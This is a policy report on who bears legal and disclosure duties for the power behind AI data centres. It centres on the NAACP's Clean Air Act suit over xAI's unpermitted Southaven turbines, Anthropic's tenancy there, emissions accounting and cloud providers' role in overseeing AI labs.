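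According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), the site had 27 turbines by December 2025, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) contradicted Mississippi, stating that such turbines do need permits. Thermal images in Simon's *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (2026) showed that the turbines kept running. xAI kept adding more. In mid-July Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* counted 59, based on emails between the state and xAI's consultants. Later that month the state counted 69, and Gaffney puts their capacity at about 1,775 megawatts. She also describes a constant drone near the turbines, like a plane that takes off and never leaves, which keeps one family's children awake.

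Meanwhile, in March 2026, the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines, three weeks after the only public hearing. The NAACP (2026) and two local groups appealed in April, but the board upheld the permit after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). According to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026), SpaceX has agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027. Some will stay longer than the state first allowed because the permanent ones are late. Neighbours may therefore end up with a permanent power plant that has permits and pollution limits.

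### What the judge has decided so far

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued X.AI Corp. and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce it in federal court. A new source that could emit 250 tons a year or more of a regulated pollutant needs a permit before construction starts, and the permit requires the best available pollution controls. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, and that is almost seven times the threshold.

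The plaintiffs want the court to impose penalties and stop the turbines until the company has permits. On 6 May they also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues.

In June the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff in order to end it. It argued that the executive branch has primacy in enforcing federal law, as E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights* reported, and that the case threatened national security. A Pentagon official said under oath that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the department into the case but refused to let it dismiss the claims. She wrote that "the Court does not consider the United States’ national security concerns relevant", according to Truthout's *Federal Judge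 Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own request for dismissal and all three arguments behind it. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that xAI argued the turbines were mobile and so exempt, the plaintiffs had no standing, and citizen suits under the Act are unconstitutional. On the first argument, the NAACP had countered that "mobile sources" means things that pollute as they travel, such as cars, trains and aircraft. Federal standards treat a turbine as stationary if it does not move itself while it works, even when mounted on a vehicle.

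Brown has not ruled that anyone broke the law. The emissions figures, the harm to residents and the claim that xAI operates the plant are still allegations. By 30 October, almost six months after the request for an injunction, she had not decided whether to grant it. Her ruling that day is the latest listed in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. On 30 November the federal government asked her for permission to appeal, according to *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026). If the government wins that appeal, it could end a private suit against any data centre it favours, and neighbours would have to rely on regulators.

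Mississippi's regulator has not changed its position since the October ruling. It said that it is not a party to the case and that "the order is not binding upon the agency", according to Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*.

The injunction matters more than the penalties. The maximum penalty is $124,426 for each day of violation. Cleanview, an energy-data firm that Gaffney quotes, estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt:

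495 MW × $10 million ÷ 365 = about $13.6 million a day

The penalty for one violation a day would be less than 1 per cent of the revenue that the first 27 turbines might make possible. Even if the court counted each turbine separately, which it may not, the penalty would be about $3.4 million a day, or a quarter of that revenue. A company that expected to pay the maximum could still decide it was worth starting early.

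### When does a customer become an operator?

The Clean Air Act's sections on new sources and hazardous pollutants define an owner or operator as anyone who "owns, leases, operates, controls, or supervises" the source. At Southaven the source is the power plant. The data centre that uses the electricity is a separate site, and renting computers there does not make a tenant the plant's lessee.

The NAACP had to address this question even for xAI, because MZX Tech owns both the land and the turbines. It alleges that xAI is also an operator because xAI took part in running the plant and in decisions about its pollution. The evidence is largely about Mayo, who wrote to the regulator about "our plans to build energy resources at our property" and was also an authorised signatory for MZX Tech. The argument resembles the test in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a Supreme Court case about toxic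 waste clean-up. The court held that an operator must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution", and that a parent company's ordinary supervision of a subsidiary's finances is not enough. Courts may read the Clean Air Act more broadly, because its definition of an operator also covers control and supervision.

None of the published facts put Anthropic in that position. SpaceX describes its contracts with Anthropic as "Cloud Services Agreements" in its share prospectus, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). The first 27 turbines were already in place when the NAACP sued, three weeks before Anthropic announced its first deal with SpaceX, so Anthropic could not have been liable for building them. A plaintiff can add defendants later, though, if it finds evidence against them.

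How close a tenant comes to being an operator depends on what it rents and what its staff decide.

| What the tenant does | Is it an owner or operator of the power source? |
|---|---|
| Rents computing and pays a monthly bill | Almost certainly not |
| Asks the landlord for more megawatts by a certain date | Probably not, unless it also directs how the landlord produces them |
| Requires the landlord to have permits, and inspects them | Probably not |
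| Leases a building together with its generators | Quite possibly, because the definition includes leasing |
| Chooses the turbines or their pollution controls, or decides when they run | Quite possibly |
| Buys the generators and hires a contractor to run them | Yes, as the owner |

The fourth row could matter to AI companies that move from cloud contracts to leasing whole buildings, as Anthropic is doing. Most data centres have diesel generators for power cuts, and these often need their own air permits. If a lease includes the generators, the tenant may take on duties it never had as a cloud customer. The fifth row could matter to OpenAI, which does not own its campus in Milam County, Texas, but controls the campus's electrical design.

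Anthropic also appears to be moving into the last row. According to RedState's *Anthropic Wants the Generators. Google Is Putting $17 Billion Into Wyoming* (2026), which relies on a Financial Times story, it has agreed to pay about $3.4 billion for access to 1.7 gigawatts of gas generation, about as much generation as SpaceX had at Southaven in July. The supplier, OnePWR, had planned to sell Anthropic electricity, but Anthropic decided to take over the equipment orders instead. Neither company has confirmed the deal.

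Both versions of the deal would cause the same air pollution, but under the first, OnePWR would have owned the generators and Anthropic would have been its customer. Under the second, Anthropic or whichever company takes title will own them, and neighbours would know whom to sue. In return, Anthropic would get more control over its power supply. *Anthropic says it will be burning lots of natural gas* (Collins, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that it expects to need a good deal of gas.

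A lawsuit can still hurt a tenant that is only a customer. If Brown ordered the Southaven turbines off, the order would bind xAI and MZX Tech. SpaceX would then have to decide which machines at Colossus 2 to shut down, and it could keep the remaining power for Grok rather than the tenant.

### What a tenant can do anyway

#### Refuse the site

A tenant has the most influence before it signs. Anthropic announced its deal for Colossus 1 on 6 May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026), the same day the NAACP asked for its injunction. Colossus 1 had permits for its remaining turbines, and a company could reasonably have chosen to rent only that data centre. But two weeks later, SpaceX's prospectus described agreements with Anthropic covering both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. By then Anthropic was renting capacity at Colossus 2, which the disputed turbines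 power.

If Anthropic had refused to rent, the turbines would probably have kept running. xAI ran turbines without permits at both sites before it had any tenants, and it was using Colossus 2 to train its next model. But the number of turbines more than doubled between April and July, as Anthropic's payments began. The rent may have encouraged SpaceX to expand, or SpaceX may have been carrying out existing plans. A refusal matters more when the landlord is still deciding whether to build, because lenders want to see a tenant before they lend.

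#### Write permits into the contract

A tenant can make the landlord promise that the power supply has every permit it needs, and reserve the right to stop paying or leave if it doesn't. The passage Willison quotes from SpaceX's prospectus gives the price, term and notice period for Anthropic's agreements but no condition about permits, though the contracts themselves may include one.

A permit requirement in the contract would need careful wording. If the contract had required SpaceX to hold "all permits that the state regulator requires", SpaceX would have met that condition at Southaven with no permits, because Mississippi required none. A promise to "comply with applicable law" would be better, but the parties could spend years arguing over whether the turbines were legal, as xAI and the NAACP are doing now. The simplest clause would let the tenant's work run only on power from a source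 that has its own air permit, even if the landlord claims an exemption. The tenant's staff could check for the permit without directing anything at the plant, so the clause should not turn the tenant into an operator.

#### Pay for cleaner power

According to the NAACP's complaint, only the 14 smallest of the first 27 turbines had selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The other 13, which supplied 313 of the 495 megawatts, had only water injection. A tenant could offer to pay for better controls, or for batteries or a grid connection that would let the landlord run the turbines less. At Southaven, that offer would make more sense for the permanent plant, since the temporary turbines are due to be removed.

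Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* repeats the company's promise to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices, and adds that it is exploring ways to invest in the communities that host its facilities. The price promise has little to do with Southaven, where the turbines are off the grid and serve one customer, and the neighbours complain about exhaust and noise. Anthropic has separately promised to address environmental impacts, but both promises are direct only where partners develop data centres for Anthropic.

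Google has promised to pay for all the power it uses at a site it has bought near Cheyenne, Wyoming. Neither company appears to have commented publicly on the Southaven turbines.

#### Leave

Both tenants can end their contracts with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Leaving would do little for the neighbours if another company took over the machines, which is likely while computing is scarce. Threatening to leave could help them more, because Anthropic is a very large customer and SpaceX might rather fix a problem than replace Anthropic. But Anthropic would risk losing computing that it badly needs, so the threat is not very credible.

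Campaigners already hold the tenant responsible for pollution. Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) attributes a larger air-pollution footprint to Anthropic than to SpaceX, citing both the generator deal and the rent Anthropic pays in Memphis. Climate Power is an advocacy group, and a ranking like this depends heavily on whether a rented site's pollution is counted towards the tenant, the landlord or both. But bad publicity can affect a company that permits can't bind, particularly one that had just filed to sell shares to the public.

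### Approving a campus without knowing who will use it

Publicity works only if people know who the tenant is, and near Tucson, Arizona, they didn't at first. In June 2025 Pima County's supervisors voted three to two to sell 290 acres to a developer, Beale Infrastructure, for a data-centre campus known as Project Blue. Officials had signed non-disclosure agreements and would not name the company that would use the campus. In July a local newsroom, Arizona Luminaria, found Amazon's cloud business named in a county memo from 2023. On 6 August Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the land, a step the developer needed to get city water.

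Water was the main objection, and the council might have refused anyway. But secrecy made the objection harder to answer, because residents could not look up how much water the same company used elsewhere or whether it had kept its promises to other towns. The county had also given its approval before the public could question Amazon, so many people distrusted the approval as well as the project. After the city refused, Beale pursued a version outside the city that would need much less water. The refusal did not stop the campus, and the city lost its influence over the site.

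In Wyoming, the user arrived late without any reported dispute. The developer Crusoe chose the site near Cheyenne, worked on the approvals and planned the power supply. Google bought the site in November 2026, announced a $17 billion investment and promised to pay for its power. That may well be better for local households than an unknown tenant with less money. Still, the promise came after much of the approval work, when local officials had less bargaining power.

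In Memphis, by contrast, everyone knew who the user was, and then the user changed. Hendrix (2026) recalls in *Inside SELC's Clean Air Case Against xAI in Memphis* that the local chamber of commerce named xAI in June 2024, although people soon asked how such a large project had moved through local government so quickly. When the county approved 15 turbines a year later, they were for a company that was training its own chatbot. Ten months after that, Anthropic had the whole building. Nobody asked the neighbours again, and the law did not require it, because the turbines and their owner had not changed.

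Disclosure at the time of approval is therefore useful but not sufficient where tenants can change. Conditions attached to the site last longer. The limits in an air permit, for example, apply to the turbines no matter who rents the computers. A county could similarly put conditions on noise, water and local spending in the zoning approval, and require the owner to report each new main tenant. The county would then rely less on a particular tenant's generosity.

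### Does renting make enforcement harder?

The ruling on the injunction should give the first real evidence of whether having tenants protects an owner in court. Before granting an injunction, a judge weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. Brown found national security irrelevant to whether the government could end the case, but SpaceX may argue that stopping the turbines would hurt thousands of businesses that use Anthropic's models. If she kept the turbines running partly for that reason, renting out the machines would have made the owner harder to stop. It would be reasonable to conclude that tenants offer no such protection if she gave their needs no weight.

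The next evidence to check would be SpaceX's correspondence with its tenants, if the plaintiffs obtain it. Emails showing that a tenant pressed for megawatts by a certain date and ignored the permits would suggest that renting weakens enforcement, and might also help establish that the tenant is an operator. If a tenant instead asked for proof of permits and the landlord then applied for them, that would suggest the opposite.

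A comparison across many sites would be more convincing than one lawsuit. Researchers could check whether rented data centres run equipment without permits more often than owner-occupied ones, and whether violations last longer once a tenant has moved in. They would need to know who rents what, and much of that is secret.

SpaceX's record does not yet suggest that tenants make it more careful. Mississippi's regulator found in July 2026, two months after Anthropic's deal, that MZX Tech had started building at its next Southaven data centre and a neighbouring property without the water-pollution permits it needed. SpaceX has told investors the fine could reach $6.1 million. Inspectors thought work on the data centre had begun around the start of the year, before the tenants arrived, so a fairer test will be whether the company gets its permits before it starts building the next one.

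## How renting changes the duties of companies that run large models

An AI company that rents its computers keeps its legal duties over model safety, because those laws apply to whoever trained the model. It avoids most duties to report energy use, which fall on whoever runs the data centre, as do the air permits at Southaven. The customer of record remains responsible for the electricity debt. Several companies at one campus can therefore have separate duties, and none of the main laws requires them to disclose publicly which power plants supplied a particular model.

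### Which law applies to whom

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as entities that "trained or initiated the training of" the largest models. The threshold is 10²⁶ computing operations, including later rounds of training on the same model, so the law does not cover a capable model trained with less. The main duties, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), are to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. Some of these duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

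These duties don't depend on who owns the chips. Anthropic would have to give California the same report on a model above the threshold whether it trained the model on Amazon's campus in Indiana or SpaceX's in Memphis. Amazon doesn't take on Anthropic's duties by hosting Claude, though it has the same duties for any model it trains above the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works in much the same way. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley. A lab that trains in Tennessee and sells in New York is therefore covered. The state's financial regulator will write and enforce the rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

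Large developers must also give that regulator a disclosure statement with their identity, contact details and, if they are privately or closely held, their owners. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The ownership disclosure concerns the company that trained the model, so a developer can complete it without naming who owns the machines.

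Renting makes one safety duty harder to carry out. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it protects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models from theft or tampering. When the developer rents its machines, the owner's staff control access to the building and often control the hardware. The developer is still answerable to California for protecting the weights, so it has to secure the owner's part of that protection by contract.

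The European Union's AI Act also attaches duties to the model. Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market have had to keep technical documentation that includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A company that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the amount of computing it used. The rule applies wherever the model was trained.

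Renting computing power can make it harder for a developer to report how much energy it used to train a model. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, includes a documentation form that asks for this figure in megawatt-hours. A developer that can't estimate it because a computing provider has withheld critical information may instead say so and describe what is missing. The developer must give the form to regulators on request but need not publish it.

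The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that fills in the details require the operator of a data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report the site's energy and water use every year. The EU publishes totals but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The reports don't break down energy use by tenant or model, and the rules apply only within the EU. Most of Anthropic's data centres are in the United States, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*.

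A model trained on rented American machines and sold in Europe may have one official energy figure, which outsiders can't see and which may be an estimate.

| Duty | Who has it | Does renting remove it from the AI company? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports (SB 53, RAISE Act) | The company that trained the model | No |
| Energy documentation for a model (EU AI Act) | The company that puts the model on the EU market | No, but the landlord may have the figures |
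| Annual energy and water report for a data centre (EU) | The data centre's owner or operator | Usually |
| Air permit for turbines or generators | Their owner or operator | Usually |
| Electricity bill | The customer of record | Usually |

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that operators that benefit from scarce grid or water capacity can reasonably be required to disclose the resources they use and show that any environmental benefits they claim would not have happened otherwise. A tenant that fills a whole campus benefits from that capacity as much as the operator does, so the argument seems to apply to the tenant too.

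### One training run, counted several ways

Emissions reports could fill some of the gap. Most companies that publish them follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private standard that sorts emissions into three categories. Scope 1 is what a company's own equipment emits, such as the exhaust from its turbines. Scope 2 is emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 is emissions from the rest of its supply chain, including services from other companies.

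When a lab rents computing from a cloud provider, the provider normally counts the emissions from the electricity in scope 2, and the lab counts the same emissions in scope 3. The overlap is deliberate, because both companies can influence the emissions. It causes an error only if someone adds the two companies' totals together.

Suppose a lab trains a model on 100 megawatts of rented computers for 90 days. Cooling and other overheads add 20 per cent, and the local grid emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour:

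electricity = 100 MW × 24 hours × 90 days × 1.2 = about 259,000 megawatt-hours

emissions = 259,000 × 0.4 = about 104,000 tonnes

The provider calculates its scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid and gives 104,000 tonnes. The market-based method counts contracts for clean power, so a provider that has bought enough renewable energy certificates can report zero. The lab may report either figure, or a third one estimated from the money it spent.

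Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on its own hardware and reported emissions of 11,390 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method. The training took 39.3 million chip-hours at up to 700 watts per chip, or about 27,500 megawatt-hours, which implies roughly the same 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour as in the example.

The result also depends on what the lab rents. The next table assumes that on-site turbines emit 0.55 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

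| Where the run takes place | What the operator or landlord can report | What the lab can report |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud data centre on the grid | Scope 2: 104,000 tonnes, or zero after certificates | Scope 3: either figure, or an estimate from spending |
| Cloud data centre with its own turbines | Scope 1: 143,000 tonnes | Scope 3: 143,000 tonnes |
| Leased building, where the lab controls the electricity use | Scope 3: 104,000 tonnes | Scope 2: 104,000 tonnes, or zero after certificates |
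| Leased building, where each says the other controls it | Scope 3, which it may leave out | Scope 3, which it may leave out |

In the arrangement in the last row, the electricity for a run can go unreported by both companies. The lab owns or leases the chips, while the landlord operates the cooling and has the utility account. If each treats the other as the party in control, both put the electricity in scope 3, which the Protocol's basic corporate standard makes optional to report. The electricity also goes unreported if neither company publishes an emissions report, which is quite possible with a small landlord and a young lab.

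California may require companies to publish some of these figures. A 2023 climate-disclosure law, SB 253, requires companies with more than $1 billion of annual revenue that do business in the state to report scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and scope 3 emissions from 2027. Business groups have challenged it in court. Anthropic is well over the threshold, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK. But a company's scope 3 total covers everything it buys, so a reader could not tell how much of it came from a training run or from a particular campus.

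Owning equipment makes it harder for a company to leave emissions out of its reports. TechRadar's *Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on natural gas turbines* describes Anthropic's reported purchase of generators as a departure from its preference for renting. If Anthropic owns and runs them, their exhaust counts toward its scope 1 emissions, which renewable energy certificates can't reduce.

### What the labs publish about energy

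Much of what the labs publish about electricity use concerns a single chatbot query. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. A more detailed Google study in August 2025 estimated that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. That figure includes idle machines and data centre overheads but not training.

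Mistral, a French lab, estimated in July 2025 that training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months had emitted 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Anthropic and xAI do not appear to have published comparable figures for a query or a training run. All the published figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, and newer systems that work on a task for hours may use far more electricity per request.

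A figure per query also explains little of a lab's total demand. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day:

2.5 billion × 0.34 watt-hours ÷ 24 hours = about 35 megawatts

Epoch AI put OpenAI's computing capacity at 1,900 megawatts at the end of that year, more than fifty times as much. That gap is too large to be explained by the few months between the two figures or by chips sometimes running below full power. Most of the rest must go to training, research, longer tasks, images, video and business customers, which the published average doesn't cover.

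Anthropic expects that training a single frontier model will soon take gigawatts of power, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Says It Will Cover Electricity Price Hikes from AI Datacenters*. A one-gigawatt training run lasting 90 days would use about 2.6 million megawatt-hours, ten times the electricity in the example.

### What investors learn from the prospectuses

Anthropic must tell investors about risks that could hurt its business, and its 2026 prospectus warns of "intense" competition for power and suitable sites, as Collins reported. In some regions where Anthropic has contracts for computing, the data centres depend on their own gas plants, according to SMARTmania's *Anthropic varuje před vlastním vstupem na burzu*. If operators can't secure enough gas or pipeline capacity, projects could be late or never open. A company that rents computing power is therefore exposed to the price of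 gas, even though the operator buys it.

Anthropic also expects hotter weather to increase the power and water needed for cooling "at the facilities on which we depend". Raimonde reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that the company expects closer scrutiny of its environmental and social effects, and that it warns some investors may stay away if they find its policies inadequate.

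More unusually, Anthropic told investors that opposition to data centres has become better organised across jurisdictions, and that its fame could draw attention to projects associated with it, TNOnline reported. Campaigners have more to gain from naming a well-known tenant than an obscure developer. Anthropic says it is expanding abroad partly to depend less on the United States.

The prospectus also mentions that New York has paused state permits for new large data centres and that Texas can cut off large electricity users in an emergency. Anthropic has a $50 billion partnership with Fluidstack for sites in both states. Infobae's *Anthropic admite que depende del gas natural para alimentar sus centros* (2026) reports that the company sees a risk to its projects if people think its search for power harms other utility customers.

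On 3 November, the day after Anthropic amended its filing, voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Ballotpedia figures cited in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The measures ranged from outright bans to new approval requirements. In Grove City, Ohio, a developer would need approval for a project of more than 50 acres or 20 megawatts. An analyst at Dell'Oro Group said that developers could move a blocked project elsewhere. Moving is easier for a tenant with several landlords than for the landlord who owns the land.

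SpaceX, which rents out computing power, warns investors in its amended prospectus (*S-1/A*) that power and water increasingly constrain the growth of its data centres. It relies "significantly" on natural gas and gas turbines, so it depends on regulators continuing to permit them. That risk factor doesn't mention neighbours' objections, although SpaceX was already fighting the NAACP's lawsuit. Its first version did not mention climate change, according to Raimonde, and SpaceX added water scarcity later.

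SpaceX reports that its AI division had computing equipment with a rated power draw of 1 gigawatt at the end of March 2026, up from 0.3 gigawatts a year earlier. Investors can't tell from this figure how much electricity the equipment used, where the power came from or which machines served tenants.

Blaine Townsend, who directs sustainable investing at the asset manager Bailard, told Raimonde that he wanted "a real accounting of environmental and social externalities" from the industry, in addition to risk factors that protect companies from liability. His complaint is fair, but a prospectus is a poor place for that accounting. Securities law focuses on what could cost shareholders money, so a company might never have to disclose that its power is dirty if that power is also cheap and legal.

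### The cloud provider as a check on the lab

A cloud provider knows how many chips an AI company uses and when, and it can switch them off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, therefore proposed legally requiring computing providers to secure the infrastructure, keep records for regulators, verify what customers were doing and withhold service from those who broke the rules. The paper argued that providers could often use information they largely already had to tell large-scale training from ordinary use and estimate the computing involved.

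The training run above shows how. A 100-megawatt campus might hold 75,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the work used 35 per cent of that capacity for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, then

75,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million = about 2 × 10²⁶ operations

The provider could tell from its billing records that the lab had used enough computing to pass the threshold in SB 53. But if the lab divided the work on one model equally among three providers, each would see about 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations, below the threshold. Splitting a single training run this way is technically difficult, but using different providers for different stages of training is easier, and Anthropic already rents from many suppliers.

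#### What became law

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks, but very little of this became law. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement a year later. The proposal covered only foreign customers, so Amazon would not have had to report on Anthropic. Export controls on AI chips also give providers reasons to check for certain foreign users, but not to check American labs.

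California came closer with SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down their machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The California State Assembly committee's analysis of its successor, SB 53, calls that bill "much narrower" and light-touch, with transparency as the main tool. SB 53 left out the duties for computing clusters, so cloud providers that monitor their AI customers mostly do so by choice or because their contracts allow it.

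#### Why a provider might be a useful overseer

Providers have acted on their own before. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It investigated only after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content, which supports Heim and colleagues' claim about how much a provider can learn from ordinary records.

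A provider may also know things about a lab's users that the lab doesn't. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic told investors its customer verification varies with how people buy its models. When a business uses Claude through Amazon's platform, Amazon has the account and payment details. If Amazon checks customers carefully, the lab has a second chance to catch a dangerous user.

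The lab can see how people use its model better than the computing provider can. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it said was sponsored by the Chinese state, using its programming tool to attack about 30 targets. A provider monitoring only chip use and power draw would probably have noticed nothing, because the attack was a tiny part of the traffic. Monitoring works best when the provider tracks the amount of computing and the lab tracks what people do with the model.

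#### Why its interests get in the way

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent computing power to Anthropic, are also its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that these roles create incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own, CNA reported. The warning was about Anthropic's business, but the same conflict affects how well the three companies would oversee Anthropic.

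Companies that both invest in Anthropic and supply its computing power lose money if they cut it off. Amazon would lose minimum payments of $110 billion over ten years, or about $0.9 billion a month on average, before any effect on the value of its shares in Anthropic. To act on a suspected safety problem, a manager at Amazon would have to recommend giving up that income on incomplete evidence, perhaps in breach of contract.

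Cloud companies that compete with the labs they supply could gain by being too strict about safety. Anthropic warned that cloud companies might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing. A provider with a legal power to suspend unsafe customers could use it to slow a rival, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the decision was made for safety or commercial reasons. Marciniak argues that private governance is most dangerous when a service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and the affected party has no effective review. All four conditions could apply to a lab whose supplier stops service during a shortage.

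The contracts don't give the power to leave to especially suitable parties. SpaceX, a rival, can leave on 90 days' notice for any reason, while the owners of the chips leased through Broadcom are tied in and were set up to collect rent rather than to monitor a laboratory.

Anthropic's move towards direct leasing will probably weaken whatever outside check there is on what it runs. The building's landlord sees how much power is used but may not know which jobs are running, and the owner of the chips may see only the rent. A duty to keep records would survive this change only if it also covered chips leased outside the cloud.

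Among the roles that Heim and colleagues proposed, record-keeping is the least affected by these conflicts. A provider that must report chip-hours above a fixed threshold to a public authority has no decision to make, and a false report would be easier to catch than a biased judgement. Reporting would add a check only if the authority had staff who could read the reports and combine those of several providers. The power to cut off supply is better left to the authority, except in emergencies.

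### Tracing a model to its power

An outsider who wants to know what powered a particular model now has to infer this from financial documents, as capefearadvisors did with the filings of Anthropic's suppliers, but these are incomplete. For example, a deal with CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its securities filings. Local news reports name some sites, such as Lambda's planned data centre in Nueces County, Texas, and Riot Platforms' campus in Rockdale.

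Even a complete list would show only where Anthropic rents. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that these financing arrangements separate the users of computing from the building owners and from the investors who ultimately bear the risk, which makes it harder to see who bears it. The same separation obscures electricity use. Four disclosures would show how the users, owners, investors and electricity use are connected.

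- The developer would name the sites where it trained each large model, with the dates and the megawatt-hours used. The EU's documentation form already asks for the energy, so the new parts are the location and publication.
- The operator would publish each site's monthly electricity use, divided between the grid and on-site plants, and name any tenant that uses more than a set share.
- The operator or its utility would name the customer of record and its parent company, so that a reader could find the electricity contract.
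- Whoever owns the on-site generators would list their air permits under the same site name that the others use.

No single company has all of this information, but each disclosure asks a company only for what it knows or can require from its supplier. Suppose the developer reports that the example run used 259,000 megawatt-hours at one campus in the spring. The operator reports that in those months 60 per cent of its power came from the grid and 40 per cent from its own turbines. A reader can then calculate the emissions:

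259,000 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.55) = about 119,000 tonnes

The reader could also check whether the turbines had permits, and whether the developer's promise to cover price increases applied to that campus.

Companies would object that publishing this information would show thieves and saboteurs where to find valuable model weights, and show competitors how much a model cost to train. The security objection is weak for the largest sites, because their owners announce them and their turbines appear in aerial photographs, but it is stronger for a smaller site with a secret tenant. Publishing a year after the model's release would address much of the concern about competitors, since the lab has usually replaced the model by then. Regulators could have the figures sooner.

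Tracing works less well once a model is in use, because a lab can move customers' requests between data centres from one minute to the next. The lab would have to count an annual share of each data centre's electricity instead. If it used 30 per cent of a campus's chip-hours in a year, it would count 30 per cent of the campus's electricity for that year, whichever models were running.
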